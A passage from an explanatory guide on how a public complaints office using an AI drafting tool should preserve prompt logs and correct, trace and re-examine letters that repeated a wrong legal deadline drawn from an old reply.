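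The European Ombudsman dealt with a similar situation in June 2026, in a case about a text message from the French president to the Commission president. The message had disappeared automatically, and Anjinho could not establish whether this happened before or after the complainant requested it. In her *Recommendation on how the European Commission dealt with a request*, she found maladministration in the handling of the request, which had gone unanswered for 15 months. She also suggested that the Commission preserve any requested document from the moment the request arrives until all challenges are over, even if its rules do not require staff to register it.

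The case did not concern AI, but the suggestion fits prompt logs well. An office needs a way to stop automatic deletion for a single case, and the staff who receive access requests must know how to use it. The office may still have good grounds to refuse access to a draft, but a court or the Ombudsman can review the refusal only if the draft exists. Under EU case law, an institution's statement that it does not hold a document is presumed true unless the applicant produces evidence to the contrary. A complainant who suspects careless use of AI will rarely have such evidence.

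### Correcting a letter that has gone out

Suppose the handler had approved the draft with the five errors. In October the physiotherapist reads that the authority has six months and is not yet late. In January an adviser shows her Article 51, and she writes back.

The office should first tell her what was wrong, because a time limit may be running. The correction should quote the incorrect sentence, give the right deadline and explain what she should do now. In this case, it should advise her to check the time limits for a national court immediately, and not to start work on the basis of the earlier letter. The office should not wait to find out whether the search, the model or the handler was at fault before sending the correction. An official should write the letter without the drafting tool, because the tool's sources may still include the same old reply.

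A correction can't restore a right that the complainant has already lost. The Commission can't extend a national court's time limit, but a frank letter may help her explain the delay to the court. This is a good reason to admit the error plainly instead of presenting the correction as "additional information". Whether the court accepts the explanation depends on national law.

The office then has to reopen the case, because it based its conclusion on a wrong deadline. The complaint should keep its original date so that the complainant doesn't lose her place in the queue. A different handler should start from the complaint and the file, and ask again whether the Commission may give her name to the member state.

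#### Finding the other letters

The old reply that caused the error has probably affected other people too. The record of retrieved passages identifies every draft for which the software supplied that reply to the model. Searching the letters for the incorrect sentence is quickest but gives a less complete list, because a language model seldom words a rule the same way twice. One letter may have "six months", another "half a year", and a third only the date on which the period supposedly ends.

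Suppose the office sent 300 letters about diplomas in the past year, and the old reply was among the passages for 60 of them. If re-reading a letter takes 15 minutes, an official can re-read those 60 in 15 hours. Without the record, she would need 75 hours to re-read all 300. She should begin with the letters to people whose time limits may still be running, and then read a sample of the other 240, in case handlers have learned the wrong rule themselves.

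Everyone who received the error should get a correction, including people who never objected. They may have stayed silent because they believed the letter.

#### Repairing the source collection

Correcting the letters does not stop the software from repeating the mistake. The office also has to remove the old reply and all its copies from the software's search, including any of the newly discovered letters it has since added to the collection. It should keep them in the archive, marked as withdrawn, so that it can show later where the error came from.

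Somebody should then rerun the affected complaints through the tool in a test system. If the six months still appear in the drafts, another source contains them or the model is supplying them from its training data. One letter that caused somebody to lose a right is also enough to suspend drafting for that type of reply under the thresholds for suspending the tool. Drafting should resume only when the six months no longer appear in the repeated test.

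#### Offering a human re-examination

A complainant should be able to ask for a new review without proving that AI caused the mistake, because she has no way to prove it. This should also apply to letters that officials wrote without AI, since a wrong deadline does the same harm whoever wrote it.

The official who re-examines the case should not have drafted or approved the first letter, and should form a view from the file before reading that letter. She needs the authority to change the outcome, because merely confirming that colleagues followed the procedure would leave any mistake uncorrected. The office should set a deadline for the new answer and warn the complainant that requesting a re-examination does not suspend the time limit for going to court.

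The workload should be manageable. If 4% of 1,000 recipients ask for a re-examination and each takes an hour and a half, the office needs 60 hours. The office should record every result, including cases where the first letter was right, and add any errors it finds to the set it uses to test reviewers.
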